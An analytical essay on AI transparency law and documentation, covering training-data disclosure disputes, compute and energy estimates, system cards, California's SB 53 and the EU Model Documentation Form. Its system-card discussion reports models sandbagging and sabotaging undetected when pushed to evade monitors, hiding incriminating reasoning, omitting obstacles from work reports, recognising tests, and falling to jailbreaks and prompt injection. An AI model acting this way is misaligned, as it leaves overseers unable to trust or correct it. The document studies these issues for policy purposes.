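On paper, California's law goes further than the EU template in some places. Developers must give a number or range for data points, where the EU template lets them tick a box, and must state whether the data contains protected works. But the law requires only a "high-level summary", with no template, no 3% rule and no list of domains. OpenAI responded with broad categories of data for its systems as a group. The law also has no penalties of its own, so to enforce it the state would probably have to sue under its general unfair competition law.

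Without shared definitions, answers can be hard to reconcile. OpenAI disclosed in California that it began collecting data around 2018. Its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI was founded. The first date may be when OpenAI started collecting data and the second when somebody first copied the oldest pages, but readers have no way to know.

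xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued California on 29 December 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). It argues that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that the wording is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property. California replies that these are ordinary facts about a product. Its attorney general called them "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports, and US courts allow states more room to regulate that kind of speech.

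On 4 March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law while the case continues. He thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech and that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court heard arguments on 18 November. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision as of 28 November. Developers still have to comply. Even a ruling for xAI would only suspend enforcement against xAI for now, because no court has finally decided the constitutional questions.

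One of the appeal judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. It is a fair question about a law with twelve open-ended topics. A more precise list might be easier to defend on vagueness, though it would make the trade-secret argument stronger. (xAI has meanwhile published summaries under the EU rules, which the AI Accountability Lab graded C and C+ for transparency.)

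### Should developers list every work?

If a novelist wants to know whether A trained on her book, neither law requires A to tell her. Rights holders argue that this makes their other rights close to useless. In the EU, for example, they can opt out of text and data mining (the automated copying and analysis of works), and a developer then needs their permission. But they can't tell whether a developer respected the opt-out unless they know what it copied. Only the developer knows that, and it has strong reasons not to disclose it.

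Even a lawsuit may not produce a convincing account of a developer's training data. In a copyright case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used for training. The judge told Meta's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. A list of training data is much more useful if someone other than the developer can check it.

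Developers have three main objections. One is trade secrecy. Rival laboratories can buy similar chips and read the same research, so the choice and mixture of data is one of the few advantages a company can keep to itself. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what to collect. California answers that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The objection seems strong for the proportions of a mixture and for unusual sources that a company worked hard to find, but it is much weaker for the fact that a developer copied a well-known newspaper's website.

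Legal exposure is probably the more pressing worry. A list of works would help anyone preparing a lawsuit, and a developer that believes its training was lawful would still have to pay for its defence. The law is also unsettled, and a case about the EU's text-and-data-mining exception is pending before the EU's Court of Justice. But one stated purpose of the summary under the AI Act is to help rights holders enforce their rights, so it's odd to object that a better summary would do so. The worry does explain why so many summaries are vague, since an exact one currently exposes a company to more risk.

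The third objection is scale. In June 2026 California's legislature was considering another bill, AB 412, which would require developers to identify the registered copyrighted works they train on. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued on Techdirt's *ai training* page that this is practically impossible. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of protected works, and some owners register software without showing the code to the public. Mullin expects such a law to help the largest AI companies, because only they could try to comply.

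This is a good argument against making developers work out who owns what, but a weaker one against making them record what they copied. A can log the web address and a digital fingerprint of every document it adds to its training data, and the novelist can then ask whether her book is there. A search service would reveal less than a published list, but it would need limits because a rival could send it thousands of queries to reconstruct the sources. It would also miss works that A copied in altered form from somebody else's site.

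A complete list of works would not explain how or why they were chosen. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that disclosure rules won't produce accountability while the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset stay hidden. A hospital worried about bias might need to know why A kept one forum and dropped another, though a novelist may not.

The European Parliament took the rights holders' side in its non-binding resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (10 March 2026). In the preamble, Parliament calls for "an itemised list identifying each item" of copyrighted content that a developer used, and states that merely naming such content reveals no trade secret. In its milder numbered requests, Parliament asks the Commission to have providers document their sources to a trusted intermediary, such as the EU's intellectual property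 office, and to keep improving the template while taking trade secrets into account.

Parliament's boldest request is that when a company doesn't disclose enough, courts should presume it used the protected works unless it can prove otherwise. Parliament also wants the company to pay the rights holder's legal costs if it loses. These rules would rightly give companies a financial reason to disclose more. But a developer can disprove the presumption only if it kept thorough records, so a small firm that never used the works but logged its data badly could lose.

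In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*, the European Commission defended the template as clear and uniform, and promised to "explore the need for complementary mechanisms" to help rights holders get information. It also mentioned a study of a possible central registry of opt-outs, which would recognise works by their digital fingerprints. It did not commit to an itemised list or to the presumption. The summaries published so far mostly leave out the domain list that the template already requires, so the Commission could help rights holders a fair amount just by enforcing that requirement.

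### Calculating company A's computing power

Training data also largely determines how much computing a model needs. For a model like A's, the usual estimate of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP) multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six:

6 × (7 × 10^10 parameters) × (1.5 × 10^13 tokens) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. For each parameter, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition to process the token, then about four more operations to work out how to adjust that parameter. The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text, but this is usually a small part of the total for a model this size.

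Either input can be miscounted. If A's model used only 10 billion of its 70 billion parameters for each token, the total would fall to 9 × 10^23. The token count includes repeats, so if A ran through all its data twice, the original total would double to 1.26 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 at which EU law presumes that a model carries systemic risk. A should therefore record the number of passes through the data, the total number of parameters and the number used for each token.

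An outsider can calculate only a minimum for model A's training compute from public documents. The model's parameter count is in the file that anyone can download, but its EU summary would state only that it used more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Assuming at least one full pass through that text, training took at least 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU has providers report the actual compute and energy figures confidentially.

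### From computing power to energy

To calculate electricity use from the number of operations, A needs to know how fast its chips worked and how much power they drew. Suppose each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of the theoretical maximum for Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip. Chips run below their maximum because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. Dividing the 6.3 × 10^24 operations by that speed gives 1.575 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 4.4 million chip-hours. With 10,000 chips, the run would take about 18 days.

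At 0.7 kilowatts per chip, this comes to about 3,060 megawatt-hours (MWh). Adding 20% for cooling and other overhead gives 3,675 MWh, or roughly 3,700. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to one assumption | Energy (MWh) |
|---|---|
| None | 3,675 |
| Chips manage 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second | 2,940 |
| Chips manage 3 × 10^14 | 4,900 |
| 1 kW per chip, to include the rest of the server | 5,250 |
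| Overhead of 50% instead of 20% | 4,590 |
| Two passes over the data | 7,350 |
| Only 10 billion parameters active for each token | 525 |

The last two rows describe a different training run. The others describe the same run on different equipment or with different things counted. Slower chips, the full server and the higher overhead together would give 8,750 MWh for the same model. Two companies could therefore report energy figures that differ by a factor of two or three, and a buyer might wrongly conclude that one had trained far more efficiently.

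If A has a meter reading, that is better than any of these estimates. If it rents its chips, it should at least know the chip-hours, because they are on the bill, and it can ask the cloud company for the rest. Either way, it should state whether the figure is measured or calculated and whether it covers the chips, the servers or the whole building. To calculate emissions, A also needs to know the source of the electricity. At 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide per MWh, its run would emit about 180 tonnes, and at 500 kilograms per MWh it would emit about 1,800 tonnes.

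### What the training figure leaves out

The 3,675 MWh covers only one successful run. Before that run, A probably trained many smaller models to compare designs and data mixtures, and it may have abandoned a large run or two when something went wrong. Afterwards, it would have trained the model further to follow instructions. If A used another model to generate synthetic data, that also used electricity. The calculation leaves out all of this, and there is no standard multiplier to account for it.

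Computing used for experiments is hard to assign to one model because an experiment can inform several. A developer could report the computing used for each model's final training run and a yearly total for all its research computing. That would avoid arguments about which model an experiment belonged to and make it harder to hide failed runs by leaving them out of every model's account.

Using a model after release can eventually take more energy than training it. Reading or producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training takes per token. At the same efficiency, A's model would have to process 45 trillion tokens to use as much energy as its training run. A popular chatbot that handled 100 billion tokens a day would reach that total in about 15 months. In practice, its energy use would match training sooner, because chips usually run less efficiently when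 generating text one token at a time.

The balance between training energy and energy in use is quite different for Company B's product. A medical note that takes 3,000 tokens to read and write would use about a quarter of a watt-hour at training efficiency, so hospitals would have to draft some 15 billion notes to match the training run. At a tenth of that efficiency, they would still have to draft 1.5 billion. Company B, or whoever runs its servers, would have to measure the energy used to draft notes, since Company A can't.

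## Documenting capabilities, risks and safeguards

A model's capabilities have no fixed value, unlike its number of training tokens, which is the same for anyone who counts by the same rule. To report how well its model summarises a patient's history, Company A has to set the model tasks and grade the answers. The result depends on which tasks A chose, how it worded them and who did the grading, so a score of 88% means very little to a reader who doesn't know the test. The same is true of results for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, and for the safeguards that should prevent such help.

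### What a usable record contains

Suppose A wants customers like Company B, and tests its model on summaries of hospital notes. B could make good use of a record like this one:

| Item | What A records |
|---|---|
| **Model version** | The file released on 12 May, with its digital fingerprint |
| **Task and grading** | Summarise each of 400 ward notes; a summary that omits an allergy or a current drug counts as wrong |
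| **Prompt, tools and effort** | Full prompt attached; no web search; default reasoning time |
| **Attempts** | One per note |
| **Overlap with training data** | None, because doctors wrote the notes after A had finished collecting data |
| **Result** | 88% right, with a 95% confidence interval of 85% to 91% |
| **Who ran the test** | A's staff ran it; two outside doctors, whom A paid, graded the answers |
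| **Safeguards** | 88% with A's content filter off; 85% with it on, because it blocked 12 notes about overdoses |

The exact version matters because developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, which studies biological risks, tested several variants of OpenAI's newest flagship model in the weeks before its release on 17 November. The variants had the same underlying parameters but different safeguards. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI sent an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full safeguards had refused all along. Depending on the variant, a tester could therefore have accurately reported that GPT-6.2 Astra almost never refused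 these requests or that it always did.

Settings cause similar confusion. Many models now let the user choose how much effort to spend on reasoning before answering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 originally reported that Fable 5 did best at "max effort" on Vending-Bench, a test in which the model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected this to "high effort". Anyone who copied the original setting would have paid for extra computing and got a worse result. Anthropic also changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections.

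Even a developer can be wrong about whether its test questions overlap with its training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the company had trained only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, but Anthropic had also trained on the public test questions. The corrected card gives scores on a third set of questions, which the puzzles' makers mostly keep private and on which Anthropic did not train. Those scores are much better evidence, but readers of the first version could not have known there was a problem.

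One way to avoid overlap is to use unpublished answers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test built from 21 unpublished results supplied by seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and estimates how likely it is to support a hypothesis. The drawback is the small sample. If each result counted as one right-or-wrong question, a model that got 14 right would score 67%, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. A reader who saw only the 67% might wrongly conclude that the model was clearly better than one that scored 57%.

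The record should also name who ran the test, because the scores a developer wants depend on the subject. A developer wants high scores on medical notes, so it will try hard to find the prompt that brings out the model's best work. It would rather see low scores on weapons, and it could get them by trying less hard. Outside testers don't have that motive, but they may have only a few days and know the model less well.

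Test results with and without safeguards are useful to different readers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model under two names. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A buyer of Fable needs scores with those safeguards on, but someone worried about theft of the model needs scores without them. For an open-weight model like A's, the scores without safeguards are more important, because people who download the model can leave out A's filter and can often weaken the model's trained refusals with a little fine-tuning.

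### One attempt or ten

The number of attempts allowed per task can change a score more than a new model does. If a model faces 100 programming tasks, it might always solve 30, never solve another 30, and have a 20% chance of solving each of the remaining 40 on each attempt. The chance that it fails one of those 40 ten times in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so with ten attempts it has an 89% chance of solving the task at least once.

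| What counts as success | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The first attempt is right | 30 + 40 × 0.2 | 38% |
| At least one of ten attempts is right | 30 + 40 × 0.893 | 66% |
| All ten attempts are right | 30 + 40 × 0.2^10 | 30% |

A developer could truthfully advertise any of these figures. The 66% is fair for a programmer who can run each attempt and see which one works. A doctor who wants a summary has no such quick check, and would have to check ten drafts against the notes to get the same benefit. The 38% is closer to what the doctor can expect, and the model is dependable on 30% of tasks.

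Attackers have an advantage over safeguards because they can keep trying and need to succeed only once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accounts for this well in one of its tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse). The model passes only if it resists all of the attacker's attempts, and OpenAI reports how the pass rate changes with the number of attempts allowed.

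OpenAI reports an average per query for another kind of attack, prompt injection. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these, up from 96.23%. If every attack had the same independent chance of working, someone who made 100 attempts would still have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 98% before. In practice, a few attacks may work reliably and most not at all, so the true figure could be quite different. The improvement is large, but a company that lets the model read thousands of strangers' e-mails should not treat 99.79% as safe.

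### The GPT-6 Astra system card

OpenAI published this card on 3 September 2026, together with the model. Most of the card covers subjects that few buyers would think to ask about. According to its table of contents, about 50 of the first 70 pages cover alignment (whether the model stays within what its makers and users intended) and monitorability (whether OpenAI would notice if it didn't). About one page covers data and training.

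OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes unflattering findings that a mere advertisement would have left out. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. It found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. The card also rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached.

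OpenAI also carefully explains what a score means in places. It built one set of safety tests from real conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It runs most of these tests without its outer filters to see how the model itself behaves, and gives 95% confidence intervals for one group of jailbreak tests.

The comparisons between models in those jailbreak tests need more caution. OpenAI used an attacking model to find prompts that defeated its earlier models, then gave the same prompts to GPT-6 Astra, which did much better. As OpenAI acknowledges, the earlier models were bound to do badly on prompts designed to beat them. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, and scores on that half are the better guide to how well GPT-6 Astra would resist a new attack.

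On other subjects the card has only a summary. In the section on data and training, OpenAI describes the datasets only as "diverse" and filtered, partly to reduce personal information. It does not give the size of the data, the parameter count or the computing power used. Anthropic also leaves out much of this information. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed. OpenAI's short section on internal use cites "the Hugging Face incident" as the reason for stricter controls but does not explain what happened.

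None of the first nine sections covers intended uses, which were a standard part of the original model card. A hospital would go to the two pages on health, which at first contained wrong numbers. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after release, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, its test of medical conversations, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a change log, but a hospital that compared models in the first half of September would have no reason to look again.

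Readers also can't easily compare one card with the next. OpenAI warns that scores in earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its tests and graders change. It dropped two prompt-injection tests on which recent models had scored close to the maximum. Little could still be learned from them, but trends are harder to follow without them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published eleven weeks later, orders its contents differently and puts the main risk ratings near the front.

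Google's cards are shorter and rely on one another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for known limitations and acceptable uses. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on tests of the larger Gemini 3 Pro for the most serious risks. Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of the company's danger levels, and the reasoning is that the smaller model is less capable. Relying on the larger model's tests saves work and is sensible as long as the smaller model is weaker in every ability relevant to those risks, which a company should show with at least a few tests.

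### Why California chose disclosure

Until recently all of this was voluntary. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, ten months after it had promised at a summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. A spokesperson said on 2 April that the card was "forthcoming", but Fortune (2025) reported a week later that it still had not appeared. People outside the company could do little more than complain. Google published a model card later that month.

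Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics how the state should govern the most advanced models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill but made a general case for disclosure.

They start from the possibility that some harms from AI will be severe and irreversible. A government that waits for such harms before acting will be too late, so it also needs evidence from simulations, modelling and adversarial tests (in which people try to make a system fail). Developers hold most of that evidence, and the industry has no settled norms for sharing it. The public knows especially little about how companies acquire data, keep models secure and test them before release, or about what the models do afterwards. Early policy choices are also hard to reverse.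 The authors therefore want governments to require publication soon and to make sure others can check what companies publish, an approach they call "trust but verify". To support this checking, they recommend protecting whistleblowers and independent testers. They also recommend a system for reporting harms, since no safety policy will prevent all of them.

Making companies publish test results by law seems useful to me, even though Bommasani and colleagues refer to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. Results from poor tests might spread false confidence, but publication also helps outsiders discover that a test is poor. The risk of poor tests suggests that a law should require companies to publish the method along with the score.

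### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, only partly does this. It requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model (one of the most capable models, which the law defines by training compute). The report covers basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this can serve as the report.

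The law therefore covers, at least in outline, who ran the tests, but it does not require prompts, numbers of attempts, overlap with training data or margins of error. It also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as roughly incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. A model that leaves allergies out of medical notes falls well outside this definition. Developers may remove details to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

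Large developers must separately publish a framework, a standing document on how they assess and reduce these risks. Readers can check each model's report against it. These developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish a similar framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's law also covers most of these developers, so they can probably reuse most of their Californian paperwork.

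EU law requires more detail about method. Under Section 2 of Annex XI to the AI Act, providers of systemic-risk models must include in their technical documentation a detailed description of how they evaluated the model, including the results, the criteria and metrics, and how they looked for limitations. Where relevant, they must also describe adversarial testing, changes such as alignment training and fine-tuning, and how the system's software components fit together. Regulators can request this documentation, but the public has no right to see it.

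Companies can voluntarily sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with these duties. A company that signs submits a "model report" to the AI Office, describing how it ran and scored each relevant test and how it elicited the model's best performance. The report compares the risk with safeguards to the risk from the model at full capability. The company must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that judgement.

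The most useful requirement may be a small one, that the company supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant test. Reading these samples will often reveal a broken test that an average score can hide. For instance, if A's graders had marked summaries wrong because they used brand names for drugs, a doctor reading the samples would probably notice within minutes.

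### Models at work inside the company

A developer may use a model for months before anyone else can, often to build the next one. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose what developers should disclose about this internal use. Their proposal covers any model that a developer uses for work that shapes its own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or testing other models. This includes publicly available models, because a model with access to the company's training systems can do damage that it couldn't do in a customer's chat window. For example, a faulty or hacked model could hide a weakness in the company's code or corrupt its successor's training data.

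The laws already require some documentation of internal use. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, and the developer must send the state a quarterly summary of its assessments of those risks. The RAISE Act requires similar confidential summaries. The EU model report must describe the model's use "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies which facts about internal use to disclose. They suggest four groups of facts, each with its own benefits and risks.

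| What to disclose | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities**: how internal models differ from public ones, their scores on tests of AI research skills, their share of the company's internal computing | Outsiders can judge how dangerous the models might be and how fast research is speeding up | Rivals learn about strategy and unreleased models, and may race to catch up |
| **Usage**: the tasks, how long models work without human steering, how much of their work experts review | Outsiders can judge how much harm an accident could do | Rivals learn working methods; light human oversight may attract criticism |
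| **Safety mitigations**: monitoring, attempts to defeat the company's own monitors, scores on misalignment tests | Outsiders get some assurance and can point out weak spots | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to avoid the safeguards |
| **Governance**: forbidden uses, who has access, responses to incidents, how often rules change | Outsiders can see whether management is adequate and who controls powerful models | Weak practices embarrass the company; it may avoid looking for problems, or excuse its own by pointing to worse rivals |

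To address the risks, they mainly propose that companies publish a general summary and give the details confidentially to regulators or trusted reviewers. A company worried about revealing an unreleased model can delay the disclosure that would reveal it, and one that doesn't want to publish its computing budget can give a rough trend. They argue that much of this would add little to what companies already disclose. For example, OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents, and Anthropic has reported that staff thought its Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive.

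Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator may still dislike what it reads in a confidential disclosure. I think this is a benefit. The harder problem is that companies may stop looking for faults they would have to report. Confidentiality helps somewhat, but requiring certain tests would help more, because companies then couldn't avoid bad news by not looking for it.

For companies that won't disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues pick four priorities: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, what safeguards are in place, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The section on internal use in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card covers safeguards fairly well, describing encryption, access controls, an alignment test that a model must pass before internal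 use, and monitoring that alerts people who can stop the work. It partly covers worrying behaviours, but it does not compare the model with others in internal use and gives no figure for human review.

That last figure would be valuable but needs a definition. If a model makes 10,000 small edits to the training code and an engineer glances at a summary of them, one company might report that an expert reviewed 100% of the changes, while another might report 0%. Charnock and colleagues ask for the method of review as well as the proportion, which helps, but two companies could still count so differently that their percentages couldn't be compared.

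They would like a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, separate from any system card. A system card appears only when a model is released, so it can miss internal work unrelated to that model. They leave "significant change" for others to define, and they haven't estimated what the reports would cost. They expect most of the cost to come at the start, when the company has to draw up an inventory of its internal models, which a large company should already have.

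I am less convinced by their view that developers have only weak incentives to mislead. They reason that the documents form a written record, which regulators can hold against a company later. That deters a lie only if somebody can eventually find out, and internal models are exactly the ones outsiders can't try for themselves. (Charnock and colleagues do recommend more outside access for this reason.)

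### Selective reporting and misuse

Critics of system cards complain that companies choose what to include. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, objected that Google's short overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly mentioned tests without giving the results. He found several cases of the same thing in Anthropic's 150-page card for Claude Opus 4.5, so length is a poor sign of completeness. A company can also run a test in several ways and publish only the most favourable result without readers knowing.

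In their defence, companies do publish bad news. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists several examples from OpenAI's November card. The new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Their resistance to jailbreaks also got worse during development, and OpenAI only partly fixed this. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model released by OpenAI to reach the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz, generally a harsh critic, praised OpenAI for admitting this.

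But disclosing some bad news doesn't show that a company has disclosed all of it. A better remedy is for the company to commit in advance, in the framework that SB 53 already requires, to a list of tests and settings for every major model. It could add tests whenever it liked but would have to give a reason for dropping one, just as it would for leaving an item on a core list blank. It would be a good enough reason that recent models all score over 99%.

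A complete and honest report could still be wrong if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. OpenAI saw more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as recognition increases, so a steady score may hide a decline in behaviour. OpenAI partly agrees. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, it added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A record should therefore state, next to the score, how often the model showed signs of recognising the test.

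The opposite complaint is that the reports reveal too much. Attackers can use an exact account of which jailbreaks worked or what a monitor misses, and future models may learn about the monitors from it. Charnock and colleagues address part of this problem by separating the training that shapes a model's behaviour from the safeguards that catch violations. A company can describe the training quite freely, because the description seldom points to a particular weakness. Details of a filter or monitor are more dangerous to disclose and belong in a confidential report.

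Timing and wording can reduce the danger further. SecureBio told OpenAI privately about the missing refusals in October or early November and published the finding in December, after OpenAI had supplied a variant that refused. Security researchers have long handled software flaws this way. Testers can also measure a dangerous skill on harmless material. In one test that Turner describes, GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. The result indicates how much laboratory work the model can do, but it doesn't give anyone a recipe for causing harm.

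Even a score published without details can help attackers, because a model reported to be very good at finding security flaws will attract people who want to exploit them. But those people would probably discover this within days by trying the model. Hospitals and banks defending themselves have less time to experiment, and they gain more from the warning than attackers do.

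## Which reader receives which information

Developers don't publish everything they document. Their system cards are public, but much of what they know about a model goes into files that few outsiders see.

The EU's rules in effect divide readers into four groups. The AI Office supervises the companies that provide general-purpose models. National authorities supervise the AI systems that other companies build on those models, such as Company B's note-drafting product. Downstream providers like B need to understand a model well enough to build on it. The public is everyone else, including rival developers, journalists, patients and even the hospital that bought B's product.

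### The Model Documentation Form

The AI Act sets minimum contents for two records. Section 1 of *Annex XI* lists what every provider must document for the authorities, and *Annex XII* lists what it must tell downstream providers. Both cover the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters and licence, and the type and origin of its data. Only Annex XI covers how the provider designed the training and why, how much data and computing power it used, and how much energy the model consumes.

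The Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form* combines the two lists and has a box beside each item for each kind of reader. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code commit to recording everything on the Form, though they can use their own layout. These are the main items:

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Name, release date, parent model, architecture** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
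| **Intended uses, acceptable use policy** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Number of parameters** | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
| **Maximum size of inputs and outputs** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Hardware and software needed** | No | No | Yes |
| **Training design and the reasons for it** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Data provenance** (tick boxes for broad kinds of source) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Cleaning and processing of data** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
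| **How the provider obtained and selected data** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Subjects, regions and languages in the data** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Checks for bias and unsuitable sources** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Amount of data** | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| **Training compute** | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| **Training time** | Days and chip-days | Range | No |
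| **Energy used for training** | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | No |

Downstream providers mostly get information about using the model, and authorities mostly get information about how the company made it. This is a sensible starting point, since providers need to know what hardware to rent and authorities don't. But some of the choices are hard to explain. Only authorities receive evidence that a model is authentic, such as a digital fingerprint of the file, although it is the providers who might download a tampered copy. Providers also aren't told which languages are in the training data, which a hospital in Lisbon would want to know.

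The largest gap is in test results. The AI Act requires the technical documentation to include the model's evaluation results, but the Form has no row for them. Providers of systemic-risk models report their results to the AI Office separately. For a less powerful model, B could receive every item meant for it and still have no test scores.

The Form and the Act also differ on parameter counts. Annex XII includes "the architecture and number of parameters" in the minimum information for downstream providers, while the Form gives them only a range for the number. A provider could defend the range as protecting a trade secret, which the Act allows for. But the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so B could reasonably ask for the exact number.

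### Company A's answers

Suppose Company A lets anyone download its model, but under a licence that forbids some commercial uses. (With a free and open-source licence that met the Act's conditions, A would not need the Form at all, because its model is below the systemic-risk threshold.) A's entries would include these:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parameters** | 7.0 × 10^10 | 50–100 billion | 50–100 billion |
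| **Training data** | 1.5 × 10^13 tokens | 2 × 10^13 tokens | Nothing |
| **Data provenance** | Public datasets, web crawling, private data from third parties | The same | The same |
| **Training design** | Next-word prediction in one pass over the data, then fine-tuning to follow instructions, with reasons | The same | Nothing |
| **Training compute** | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Nothing |
| **Training time** | 18 days; 180,000 H100 chip-days | Less than a month | Nothing |
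| **Training energy** | 3,700 MWh | 3,700 MWh | Nothing |

The range in B's column is pointless in this case, because B already has the exact count from the file it downloaded.

The national authorities' compute figure is ambiguous because the Form doesn't specify how to reduce it to a power of ten. A could drop the leading digits of 6.3 × 10^24 and write 10^24, or round to the nearest power of ten and write 10^25. The second figure is the systemic-risk threshold, so an authority might wrongly think that A's model had reached it.

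Rounding also hides less than it seems to, because a reader can combine the rounded figures. Suppose A had kept its exact parameter count private. A national authority would still know that the model had 50 to 100 billion parameters and that A had trained it on about 2 × 10^13 tokens, meaning between 1.5 and 2.5 × 10^13. The authority could then use the usual formula, assuming one pass over the data, to work out that training took between 4.5 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

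The authority could use the energy row to work out A's compute more precisely than the rounded figure. A has to report energy to two significant figures and describe how it measured or estimated it. If A estimated energy from its compute, and stated the speed and electricity use of its chips, the authority could work backwards from 3,700 MWh to about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Google's worry that harmless-looking facts become revealing in combination therefore applies to the Form too. National authorities have to keep the information confidential, so this may do little harm, but it makes the rounding of the compute figure look rather arbitrary.

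### Who has to ask

Under the Code of Practice's *Transparency Chapter*, a model provider should make the items meant for downstream providers available to them without waiting for a request. The AI Office gets its more detailed version only if it asks. It must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, and can ask only for items it strictly needs at the time. A national authority that wants information from the Model Documentation Form goes through the AI Office.

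A must also publish contact details for requests from B and the AI Office. B can ask for further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to meet its own legal duties. A has 14 days to answer, except in unusual circumstances, and can protect its trade secrets. B could get the missing test scores this way, if it knew to ask for them.

The public has no right to see anything on the Form, though providers have a separate duty to publish a summary of their training data. Signatories are only "encouraged to consider" publishing some or all of the Form. For open-weight models, however, informing downstream providers partly overlaps with informing the public. The developer doesn't know who has downloaded its model or who plans to build on it, so its easiest course is to post the items meant for downstream providers beside the model, where anyone can read them.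 A company that sells access through its own servers can put the same items behind a customer login.

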